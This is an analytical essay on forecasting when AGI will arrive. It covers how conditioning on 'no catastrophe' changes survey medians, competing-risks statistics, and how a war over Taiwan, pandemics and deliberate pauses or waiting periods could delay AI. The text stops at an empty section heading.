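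Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades off, largely because he thinks benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how near it is than Lifland does. Even if both forecast next year's scores correctly, they will still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

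In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was also unrelated to their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust. That result concerns risks, but short-term accuracy is probably similarly limited as evidence about whose arrival dates to trust.

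### Should everyone move their median earlier?

The argument for revising the AGI date too is that repeated errors in the same direction reveal a bias. For example, a forecaster may have assumed that the time horizon doubles every seven months when it doubles every four. If they kept the same AGI date after seeing the faster pace, they would correct the error in their short-range forecasts but leave it in the long-range one.

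The strength of the evidence for bias depends on whether the surprises are independent. A forecaster might think there is a 30% chance that they systematically expect too little from AI, and that a given surprise has a 50% chance of happening if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. One surprise would raise the 30% to 68%. Four independent surprises would raise it above 99%, but four test scores that jump because of one new training method are closer to a single surprise. Much of the recent run of surprises has a common cause, the faster trend since 2024.

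The argument against moving all forecasts earlier is that many forecasters have already made the correction. Todd fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and found that his later forecasts were more accurate. The Metaculus median for AGI has moved ten years earlier since 2022. Moving these dates again because of the old errors would count the same evidence twice. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

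Forecasters do not always underestimate progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey of AI researchers about six years later, after the release of ChatGPT. It found their predictions for 32 milestones "just right" overall, although deciding whether AI had reached each milestone was partly subjective. Progress on one kind of task can also leave others unsolved. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but machines still couldn't do most human work decades later.

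Part of the wait for transformative AI may have little to do with benchmarks. A forecaster might expect AI to take twelve years to become capable enough and people to take another ten to put it to use. If AI is improving twice as fast as the forecaster thought, the first stage takes six years and the total falls from 22 years to 16. The total would halve only if adoption also sped up, and forecasts of jobs and growth show no sign of that so far.

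Forecasters who expect late dates because they assumed slow technical progress, and who have not yet revised that assumption, therefore have the most reason to change their forecasts. The FrontierMath results are much weaker evidence against a forecast of 2050 based on how slowly hospitals and regulators change. The first real test of longer-range views will come in 2030, when the next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve. In that tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

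## What does "conditional on no other catastrophe" do to a forecast?

Researchers' dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 conference attendees to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress", and the attendees' median date was 2050. In their polls of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Later surveys adopted the same sentence. According to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, it applies to the HLMI dates from both 2016 and 2022.

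The purpose is sensible. AI researchers know about AI and have no special knowledge of nuclear war, so the survey tries to leave the war out. But there are two ways to leave it out, and they give different dates. With the forecast that leaves nothing out, that makes three medians:

- The overall median is the date by which AI has arrived with 50% probability, counting the chance that a catastrophe prevents it.
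- The AI-first median is the median date among only those futures in which AI arrives before any catastrophe.
- The catastrophe-removed median is the median date if catastrophes cannot happen and AI development simply runs on.

For now, a catastrophe means an event that ends AI research for good.

The survey's sentence rules out the overall median but is consistent with either of the other two. In probability theory, assuming something normally means discarding the futures in which it is false, which gives the AI-first median, but many respondents probably do something else.

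### Garrabrant's argument

The AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant explained the problem in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, using an imaginary forecaster, Alice. If nothing else could go wrong, Alice would expect AGI within the next 100 years, with every date equally likely. If AGI could not happen, she would expect a nuclear war that causes extinction within the same 100 years, again with every date equally likely. The two dates are independent, and whichever event happens first prevents the other.

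Alice's median for AGI is 50 years if she ignores the possibility of war. To give her median conditional on no war happening first, she has to discard every future in which war comes before AGI. She keeps 90% of the futures in which AGI is due in year 10, because war has had little time to happen, but only 10% of those in which it is due in year 90. In most of the remaining futures AGI comes early, and Garrabrant gives their median as 33 years.

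That figure is actually the mean for the remaining futures. The share of them with AGI by year t is 1 − (1 − t/100)², which gives a median of 29 years, so the effect is slightly larger than Garrabrant claimed. The risk of war brings Alice's conditional median forward by two decades, although war doesn't speed up AI research in her model. The same risk pushes her overall median back to the end of the hundred years, because AGI and war are equally likely to come first and her overall probability of AGI only reaches 50% then.

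Garrabrant suspects that most people who hear the question answer as if war could not happen, and thinks this is the more useful thing to discuss. He proposes a way to get that answer from a distribution over futures. Alice draws a future at random and keeps it if it ends in AGI. If it ends in war at time t, she draws again from the futures in which neither event had happened by t, and repeats this until she gets one that ends in AGI. Ordinary conditioning also amounts to replacing the war futures, but it produces extra early dates because it draws the replacements from all futures, including those in which AGI arrived before t.

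The procedure returns Alice's original median of 50 years. In 37.5% of her futures, AGI arrives within 50 years and before any war. In another 37.5%, war comes first within those 50 years. If war comes in year 25, for example, AGI arrives in the eventual replacement at a random date between years 25 and 100, so the chance of AGI by year 50 is one in three. That is also the average chance over all the possible war dates. A third of 37.5% is 12.5%, which brings the total chance of AGI within 50 years to exactly 50%.

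A commenter on the post suggested keeping the AI-first futures and giving them unequal weights instead. The correct weight is one divided by the probability that war would not have started before AGI arrived. For Alice, a future with AGI in year 20 counts 1.25 times and one with AGI in year 80 counts five times, which makes up for the late arrivals that war removed.

### The three medians as formulas

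The arithmetic is simpler with constant hazard rates. Let *a* be the yearly hazard rate of AI and *c* that of catastrophe, and suppose the two are independent. With catastrophes removed, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is e^(−at). Setting this equal to one half gives

catastrophe-removed median = ln 2 / a

where ln 2 is about 0.693. When both events can happen, the chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−at) × e^(−ct), or e^(−(a+c)t). For AI to arrive first in a short interval dt around time t, neither event can have happened earlier, and AI must then arrive. The probability of that is a × e^(−(a+c)t) dt. Adding up all the intervals from now to time t gives

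overall probability of AI by time t = a/(a+c) × (1 − e^(−(a+c)t))

The first factor, a/(a+c), is the chance that AI ever comes first. Dividing by it leaves only the AI-first futures, in which the cumulative probability is 1 − e^(−(a+c)t). Therefore

AI-first median = ln 2 / (a+c)

Setting the overall probability equal to one half gives the remaining median:

overall median = ln(2a/(a−c)) / (a+c)

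This exists only if *a* is greater than *c*. Otherwise a catastrophe is at least as likely as AI to come first, and the overall probability of AI never reaches 50%.

Suppose AI has a half-life of 50 years and catastrophe has one of 100 years, meaning that each would have a 50% chance of happening within that time if the other could not happen. The hazard rates are then about 1.4% and 0.7% a year. The median time until AI arrives is 33 years given that AI comes first, 50 years if catastrophe is impossible, and 67 years overall, counting the cases where catastrophe prevents AI.

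The last formula isn't needed to find the overall figure. AI comes first in two thirds of all futures, so the overall probability reaches 50% when AI has arrived in three quarters of those futures (0.5 divided by 2/3). This calculation doesn't assume constant hazard rates or independence. Readers can work out the overall forecast from the AI-first distribution and the probability that AI comes first, but not from the AI-first median alone.

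### Long waits and short ones

The choice of median hardly matters to someone who expects AI soon. With an AI half-life of 5 years and a catastrophe risk of 0.5% a year, the three medians are 4.8, 5.0 and 5.1 years. The table keeps the risk at 0.5% a year and uses longer half-lives.

| Catastrophe-removed median | AI-first median | Overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
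| 20 years | 17.5 years | 21.4 years |
| 50 years | 37 years | 60 years |
| 100 years | 58 years | 165 years |

As long as the gaps are small, they grow roughly with the square of the wait. Increasing the wait from 5 years to 20 makes them about fifteen times as large. For a forecaster whose median is one year away, all three dates would fall within four days of each other.

The 2023 survey is in between, since its HLMI date of 2047 was 24 years away. At a catastrophe risk of 0.5% a year, the overall median is about 2049 if respondents imagined a world with catastrophes removed. If they conditioned in the strict sense, the median with catastrophes removed is 2052 and the overall median is 2055. Everyone who answered the HLMI question saw the same condition, so the data cannot show which they did.

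The formulas can also test one explanation for the 69-year gap between the survey's dates for HLMI and full automation of labour. Only the HLMI questions include the no-disruption condition, which Grace and colleagues mention as a conceivable reason for the gap.

Suppose the condition accounts for the whole gap between 2047 and 2116, and both are medians for the same event. If 2047 is the median date assuming catastrophes can't happen, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 2.9% a year, with a nearly even chance that one comes before AI. If 2047 is the median only among futures in which AI comes first, a risk of 1.3% a year is enough, but the chance that a catastrophe comes first is still 46%. Milder disruptions would have to be even more common to produce the same gap.

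The condition explains the early dates even less well. In the survey, the 10% date is ten years later for full automation (2037) than for HLMI (2027). There is little time for a catastrophe before the probability of AI reaches 10%, so leaving out the condition should move that date by less than four years on either reading. The condition may contribute to the gap, but the difference between "tasks" and "occupations" must matter more.

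### When the risks are linked

Garrabrant's procedure gives the right answer for Alice because her two dates are independent, but in real forecasts the dates may well be related. Another commenter points out that military needs drove early computing (the computer ENIAC calculated artillery tables and ran simulations for nuclear weapons), so conflict between states could make AI arrive sooner and nuclear war more likely.

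A race to build AI could do the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the great powers are in such a race. If there is a race, AI and a research-ending war each have a half-life of ten years. If there is no race, AI has a half-life of 40 years and there will be no war.

| Calculation | Median |
|---|---|
| War removed, but any race continues | 18.6 years |
| Only futures in which AI comes first | 19.3 years |
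| Garrabrant's replacement procedure | 24.1 years |
| Overall | 40.2 years |

Conditioning on AI coming first now gives a slightly later date than removing war. It still favours early arrivals within the race futures, which pulls the date earlier. But it also discards half of the race futures, where AI comes fastest, and none of the peaceful ones, which pushes the date later by slightly more.

The replacement procedure is off by more than five years. When war ends a race to build AI, the procedure draws a substitute from all the futures still intact at that date. As time passes, more and more of these are peaceful ones where AI takes decades, so the procedure replaces futures in which AI was coming soon with ones in which it arrives much later.

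A deeper problem is that "remove war" can now mean two things. The median is 18.6 years if the race continues without leading to war, but 40 if there is no war because there is no race. One commenter made a similar objection, that the new procedure's meaning is unclear when the same political and technical developments affect both events. The commenter thought it simpler to ask what Alice would predict if she took the other considerations out of her model. That question is easier to understand, but Alice still has to decide whether to take out the race.

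### What outcomes alone cannot reveal

Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. A man who dies of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer, so researchers testing a cancer drug have to define what they mean by the risk of dying of cancer. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, distinguish the risk "without elimination" of competing events, which corresponds to an overall forecast, from the risk "under elimination" of them, which corresponds to a forecast with catastrophe removed. The difference can be serious in practice, because a drug that caused fatal heart attacks would reduce deaths from prostate cancer without treating the cancer.

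Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that researchers cannot calculate the second kind of risk from records of the first. A model with independent causes of death will exactly fit any perfect record of when every animal in an experiment died, and of which cause. So will infinitely many models in which the causes are linked, and these can disagree about how long the animals would have lived with one cause removed. Since the independent model fits any such record, a good fit is no evidence that the causes are independent.

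Tsiatis gives an example with two linked causes of death. If only the first cause existed, half of the animals would be dead after 6.9 units of time. A statistician who wrongly assumed the causes were independent would calculate 4.7 units if the link were fairly weak and 2.9 if it were strong.

The theorem means that two people can agree completely about what will happen and still disagree about when AI would arrive if no catastrophe could come first. Suppose a second forecaster gives the same probabilities as the first, for every future date, that AI has come first, that war has come first and that neither has happened, but thinks AI and war are independent. The second forecaster's catastrophe-removed median is 24 years, the figure the replacement procedure produced, while the first forecaster's is under 19. Asking them which event will come first, or when, would not reveal this difference,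 so one would have to ask how they think the risks are connected.

Analysts usually handle this by assuming that the risks are independent, or that they depend on each other in a particular way. *A review on competing risks methods for survival analysis* (2022) describes such assumptions as untestable, and *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) adds that independence rarely holds. Some statisticians object to the very idea of a date at which an event would have happened if something else had not happened first. *Understanding competing risks* lists among the criticisms that such dates are hypothetical because nobody can observe them.

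AI forecasters are in a somewhat better position than these statisticians. A medical researcher sees only actual deaths and has to work back to what would have happened otherwise. Forecasters often begin with a model of the technology that contains no wars, as Davidson did, so they already have a distribution with catastrophes removed and need only add the risks. The theorem causes more trouble for readers who see someone else's overall forecast and want to know what that person thinks about AI. It also matters if the technology model leaves out war but implicitly depends on a race that might cause one, for example by assuming that governments will keep paying for ever larger data centres because their rivals do.

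### Catastrophes that delay AI

Many disasters would slow AI research without ending it. A longer setback pushes the median later, but only until the forecaster counts the disaster as a catastrophe and the condition excludes it. Suppose that AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 years if all goes well, which gives a median of 30 years. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that a disaster is about to strike and set research back. The median becomes 34 years if the setback is 10 years, 42 if it is 30, and 50 if it is 50. If the forecaster then decides that a disaster this bad is a catastrophe and conditions on its not happening, the median drops back to 30.

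A commenter on Garrabrant's post described this jump, using the first human landing on another planet as an example. As the possible disaster gets worse, the expected date moves later, as it should, until the disaster is bad enough for the condition to exclude it. Then the date suddenly moves earlier. The survey wording has the same weakness because it doesn't define a "major" disruption. Two respondents who both fear a ten-year depression could give different dates because only one of them thinks it counts as major.

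Forecasters can avoid the jump by letting a disaster change the speed of research. Suppose the half-lives are again 50 years for AI and 100 years for disaster, and that research never recovers its former speed after a disaster. The overall median is then 55 years if a disaster halves the hazard rate of AI, 59 years if it cuts the rate to a quarter, and 67 years if it stops research completely. The median among futures in which AI arrives before any disaster is 33 years in all three cases, so it doesn't reflect how bad the disasters are.

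Statisticians call this a multistate model because the process moves between states, which here are normal research, slowed research and the arrival of AI. *Multistate models as a framework for estimand specification in clinical trials* (2022) applies the approach to trials in which an intermediate event complicates the result. It recommends carefully defining what is being estimated and avoiding quantities with no real-world interpretation.

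### Choosing a number and asking for it

A strict version of that advice would leave only the overall forecast. *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (Andersen and Keiding, 2010) proposes three rules for statistics of this kind: do not condition on the future, do not count people as at risk after they have died, and "stick to this world". The AI-first median breaks the first rule because nobody knows today which event will come first, and the catastrophe-removed median breaks the third because it describes a hypothetical world without catastrophes.

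The overall forecast is the right one for personal planning, because someone deciding how much to save or what to train for faces whatever happens, including catastrophes. They also need the probabilities of the other outcomes. With half-lives of 50 years for AI's arrival and 100 years for a catastrophe, there is a one-in-three chance after 33 years that AI has come first, a one-in-six chance that a catastrophe has, and an even chance that neither has happened.

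Estimating total risk also requires overall probabilities, because catastrophe-removed ones count some futures twice. With the same half-lives, AI has a 75% chance of arriving within a hundred years and catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening, if each is considered without the other. These add up to 125%, which is impossible if only one of the two can happen. The overall chances are 58% for AI and 29% for catastrophe, with a 12.5% chance of neither. If AI has a 10% chance of turning out disastrously once it arrives, the total risk of disaster over the century is about 35%. Using the catastrophe-removed figures would give 57.5%.

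A forecast used in an argument about technology need not describe this world, where a catastrophe could come first. Suppose two people agree that AI would take a median of 50 years in an undisturbed world, but one ignores war and the other gives it a half-life of 100 years. If both report AI-first medians, which assume that AI arrives before any war, the one who worries about war seems to expect AI 17 years sooner. If both report overall medians, which include the chance that war prevents AI, the same person seems to expect it 17 years later. Only the catastrophe-removed median, which is 50 years for both, shows that they agree about the technology.

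The AI-first distribution has a narrower use, in planning work that matters only if AI arrives. A team developing safety methods for advanced AI gains nothing from having them ready in futures where war comes first, so it should base its deadline on the AI arrival dates in the futures where the methods will be needed.

Each number needs its own question:

| Number wanted | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
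| Overall median | By what year is there a 50% chance that AI of this kind will exist, allowing for anything that might delay or prevent it? Answer "never" if you think the chance will not reach 50%. |
| AI-first median | How likely is it that AI of this kind will exist before any catastrophe ends AI research? Suppose you learned that it did. By what year would you then give it a 50% chance of existing? |
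| Catastrophe-removed median | Imagine that no war, pandemic or other disaster will interrupt AI research, and that everything else, including rivalry between countries, goes as you now expect. By what year would there be a 50% chance that AI of this kind exists? |

Under the last wording, respondents still account for the race and exclude only the war. A survey could equally ask them to exclude both, as long as it does so explicitly. It should also specify whether a deliberate pause counts as an interruption.

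Better wording might not change the answers much. One commenter on Garrabrant's post strongly suspected that most respondents already imagine a world without catastrophes, so the new question would only make that assumption explicit. AI Impacts could test this by giving each version to a random half of its respondents, as it already does with years and probabilities.

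## Which wars, pandemics and pauses could delay AI, and by how much?

A few events would end AI research for good, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Many more would only delay it, including a severe pandemic, a long depression or a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Governments and companies could also slow AI on purpose, through regulation, a voluntary pause or a treaty.

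Forecasts differ in whether they exclude wars, pandemics and pauses. AI Impacts tells respondents to the HLMI question to assume no major disruption, without saying whether a pause counts. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project exclude only a "substantial deliberate slowdown", so a war that delayed AI until 2030 would count against their forecast of 2027, but a treaty with the same effect would not. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". The main Metaculus question has no such condition, so its forecasters have to account for wars, pandemics and pauses.

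Forecasters who assume only that AI development won't be paused may overlook war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes forecasters for rarely saying how likely they think a war is, and for mostly assuming that any conflict with China would be about AI. China's leaders might invade Taiwan for reasons that predate AI, before they take AGI seriously.

### How likely are the disruptions?

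The best-known probabilities for nuclear war and pandemics come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament and the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's estimates cover a hundred years and include only events that cause extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects.

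casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, set the main question about Taiwan on Metaculus. The play-money market Manifold has a similar one, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* The table converts each forecast into a constant yearly rate and applies that rate to 5 and 25 years.

| Event | Forecast | Yearly rate | Over 5 years | Over 25 years |
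|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022: 4% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Experts, 2022: 8% by 2100 | 0.11% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Engineered pandemic, catastrophe | Superforecasters, 2022: 0.8% by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Engineered pandemic, catastrophe | Experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Nuclear war, no recovery | Ord, 2020: 1 in 1,000 in a century | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.025% |
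| Engineered pandemic, no recovery | Ord, 2020: 1 in 30 in a century | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus, July 2025: 41% before 2035 | 5.4% | 24% | 75% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus, November 2025: 10% before 2028 | 4.8% | 22% | 71% |
| Invasion of Taiwan | Manifold, May 2026: 32% before 2030 | 10% | 41% | 93% |

Nuclear war and engineered pandemics hardly affect a five-year forecast. Even if all of these catastrophes ended AI research for good, the experts' two rates together would push a 25-year median back by only about seven months. Most of them probably wouldn't end it, since a war that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most researchers alive. The rates are also far below the 1.3% a year needed to explain the gap between the survey's two dates. (The tournament's totals for all causes, 9% and 20% by 2100, are the wrong ones to use here, because they include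 catastrophes that AI itself causes.)

An invasion of Taiwan is much more likely, but the 25-year figures are not reliable forecasts, because they assume that today's tension will last for a generation. The Metaculus forecasts of July 2025 imply that the annual chance falls from about 8% in 2026 and 2027 to 3.4% in the early 2030s. At 3.4% a year, the chance over 25 years would be 58%.

The immediate risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan seems to have fallen as well. Between July and November 2025, Metaculus forecasters cut their probability of an invasion before 2028 from 20% to 10%. By October 2026 American officials thought one unlikely before 2028, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have set back China's military preparations, and its leaders hope for a favourable result in Taiwan's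 2028 election. They may consider force afterwards if the pro-independence party wins again. Much of the risk therefore falls after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher, but before Metaculus's median for AGI.

The longer-term risk has not clearly fallen. In June 2026, 19 Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion of Taiwan a 41% chance if China does not renounce force, and 10% if it does. China could also cut off Taiwan's chip exports without invading. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a full-scale blockade at 40% before 2030 and 70% before 2035.

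### Ten conditions for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to include wars, pandemics and pauses in a forecast. It sets a high standard for transformative AGI, which must be able to do nearly all valuable work for no more than human labor costs and must already be in use on a large scale. The paper lists ten conditions for reaching that standard by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are met.

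| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn skills faster than humans do | 40% |
| AI that replaces one person costs under $25 an hour to run | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
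| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |

The first five multiply to 1.1% and the last five to 38%, which makes 0.4% overall.

Their probabilities for derailment rest on short arguments. They expect a severe depression about once in 200 years, which gives a 10% chance in twenty years. They think a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AI past 2043, so the combined risk is 5%. For war, they cite Taiwan and the possibility that a country such as Russia would lash out if American AGI threatened its exports and military power. They also think that an early superintelligence, too expensive for ordinary work, might advise people to slow down.

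Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a small number. They defend their estimate by arguing that the steps are generic and that they adjusted each probability for a world already on the way to AGI. In that world, they expect more regulation and war, but also much faster construction of chip factories.

Critics doubted that the adjustments were consistent. If the five technical conditions have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, then in most futures where they are met, this happens just before the deadline, which leaves little time for a later war to derail anything. The paper's 62% risk of derailment over twenty years amounts to about 4.8% a year. If the danger began only when an early, expensive AGI appeared in 2040, the same rate would give a 14% risk by 2043.

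The authors replied that derailments could happen at any time before 2043, so a pandemic in 2025 would have counted. They first estimate the chance of reaching AGI by 2043 in a world without derailments, and then the chance that nothing derails a world otherwise on track. On this reading, a world due to reach AGI later is easier to derail. A two-year delay would make a world heading for AGI in 2042 miss the deadline, while one heading for 2033 could lose nine years and still meet it.

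That answers the objection for Taiwan and depressions. It works less well for dangers that depend on AGI being close, such as pandemics that people engineer with its help or public alarm over lost jobs. Those dangers would have less than twenty years to occur unless, as the authors expect, AGI exists for a long time before it meets their full standard.

A second objection is that the conditions are correlated. If chip production has grown massively, as the fifth condition requires, much of it will probably be outside Taiwan, so losing the island would do less damage. Strict regulation would slow work on algorithms and chips, so it is less likely in a world where that work has succeeded. The authors accepted the point about Taiwan and said they might have relied too heavily on where the factories are today.

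The technical conditions overlap too, since better algorithms would make AI cheaper to run and robots easier to control. If the five percentages are really separate estimates for closely linked events, the chance that all five conditions are met could be as high as the lowest percentage, 16%.

The list also includes five events that would slow AI and none that would speed it up. One critic proposed adding an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of putting a world that is behind schedule back on track, the forecast for 2043 rises from 0.4% to over 14%. If each has a 1% chance, it rises to about 3%. The authors agreed that including such events was reasonable and would make the forecast much higher.

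Progress since 2023 has made the technical half of the paper's estimate very hard to defend. Its lowest figure, a 16% chance that running costs fall far enough, assumes that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. The paper allowed for AI needing ten thousand times less than that. Today's models run on a tiny fraction of the computing power the paper attributes to a brain, yet companies pay for them to do software tasks that take skilled people hours. There is less evidence about robots. AI that could do every office job but could not repair a boiler would still fail the paper's test, so even the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of automating white-collar work before 2028 doesn't show that the forecast for 2043 is wrong.

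The risk of derailment now makes a bigger difference to the result. In the original estimate, removing all five derailments would have raised the probability only from 0.4% to 1.1%. For someone who now gives the technical conditions a joint probability of 50%, removing the derailments raises the overall probability from 19% to 50%. But that person may also expect AI much sooner, and at a derailment risk of 4.8% a year, the chance of avoiding derailment for five years is 78%.

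### How long would the delays last?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI, and estimates of how long it would take to replace its output vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up. Under another, world production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected a delay of a few years while Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, bought capacity from Samsung and adapted its designs to Samsung's factories.

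A possible war over Taiwan moves the median forecast by much less than the war would delay AI, because the war may not happen. Suppose that, without a war, AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years, so the median wait is 10 years. A 30% chance of war in the near future raises the median to 10½ years if the war would delay AI by 20 months, 11½ if it would delay AI by five years, and a little over 14 if it would delay AI by fifteen.

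Those figures apply the same delay to every date, which is too simple. During a war, researchers could keep improving software with the chips already in American data centres. An invasion should therefore delay AI less if AI is on course to automate its own research in 2027 than if progress depends on another decade of growth in computing power.

A conflict over Taiwan would also leave less money for data centres. Vision of Humanity reports estimates that a blockade would reduce world economic output by 2.8% in its first year, and that a full-scale war would cost $10 trillion in all. Other wars do much less harm to AI research. After war closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI found that electricity became much more expensive in large parts of Europe and Asia, but not in the United States. METR still found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

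AI progress could make a conflict more likely. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that if China's leaders concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might look for ways to slow US progress. The risk of sabotage or war would then be highest when transformative AI was about to arrive. A forecaster who treated the risk of conflict as independent of AI progress would give too much probability to early dates.

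### Pauses and waiting periods

In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic loses very little progress because its other research continues in the meantime.

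Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the delay to earlier milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
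|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 months | Lifland |
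| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3½–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But every new model has to wait, so the lost time adds up. The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence because they all come from the AI Futures Project's models. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

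A law could delay AI by more. In December 2026 a California senator introduced SB 27, a bill that would limit the share of computing power that large developers spend on AI research and impose a waiting period on new models. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might, "quite optimistically", delay AI by a year or so. Companies could avoid much of its effect by researching with smaller models, which the bill exempts. It may also come too late, since its limits would start in April 2027 and Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is now May 2027.

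The longest delays would need an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could continue safely. Their agreement has no fixed end date, so a forecaster would have to guess whether anyone will sign it and how long it would last.

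### How should a possible pause enter a forecast?

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar describes a panel of professional forecasters from the Swift Centre. As a group, they gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or required by law, will delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI by a year or more. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how fast China would catch up and whether it would join the slowdown.

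Oscar then added the panel's range of delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which moved the median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI back by seven to nine months, about twice the median delay of four months. When the possible arrival dates are spread over several years, the median shifts by roughly the mean delay, and a few long pauses raised that mean to eight months. The chance that such AI has not arrived by the end of 2028 rose from about 20% to about 40%.

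This calculation assumes that a pause is equally likely whether AI is one year away or ten, but the panel's answers suggest otherwise. Four members put the chance of government-mandated slowing of at least a month at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. Those in the lower group tended to expect AI sooner. Legislatures need time to act, so pauses may mainly affect futures in which AI is still several years away. If so, they will delay the later dates by more than this calculation suggests and the earliest ones by less. But several panel members thought that a long pause might require an AI-caused catastrophe first, and very fast progress could cause one.

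The chance of a treaty could leave a forecast's median almost unchanged while moving its later dates by a decade. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2030 if nobody intervenes, then allows a 15% chance that a treaty soon halts development until 2040. If the probability between 2027 and 2030 is spread evenly, the median moves back by about eight months. The 90% date moves from 2030 to some time after 2040, because the scenarios without a treaty add up to only 85%.

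A single forecast date can hide changes that cancel out, so it helps to publish two forecasts, one that assumes no pause and one that includes the probability and possible lengths of a pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that in 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, though not yet for the slowdown itself. Their letter is some evidence that AI research is about to accelerate, which should move the no-pause forecast earlier. It is also some evidence that a pause is becoming more feasible, which should push the overall forecast later. Because these effects might cancel out, someone who published only the overall median might not change it.

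The forecast without a pause is also the one governments need when deciding whether to impose a pause. If forecasters assume that governments will probably act, they will forecast later dates, which make the problem look less urgent and weaken the case for a pause.

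## How should one person hold and revise a distribution over dates?

Someone who has read these forecasts still has to decide what to believe, and no formula can do that for them. A fairly simple procedure turns their vague opinions into a distribution over dates, and probability theory gives rules for revising it.

### Building the distribution

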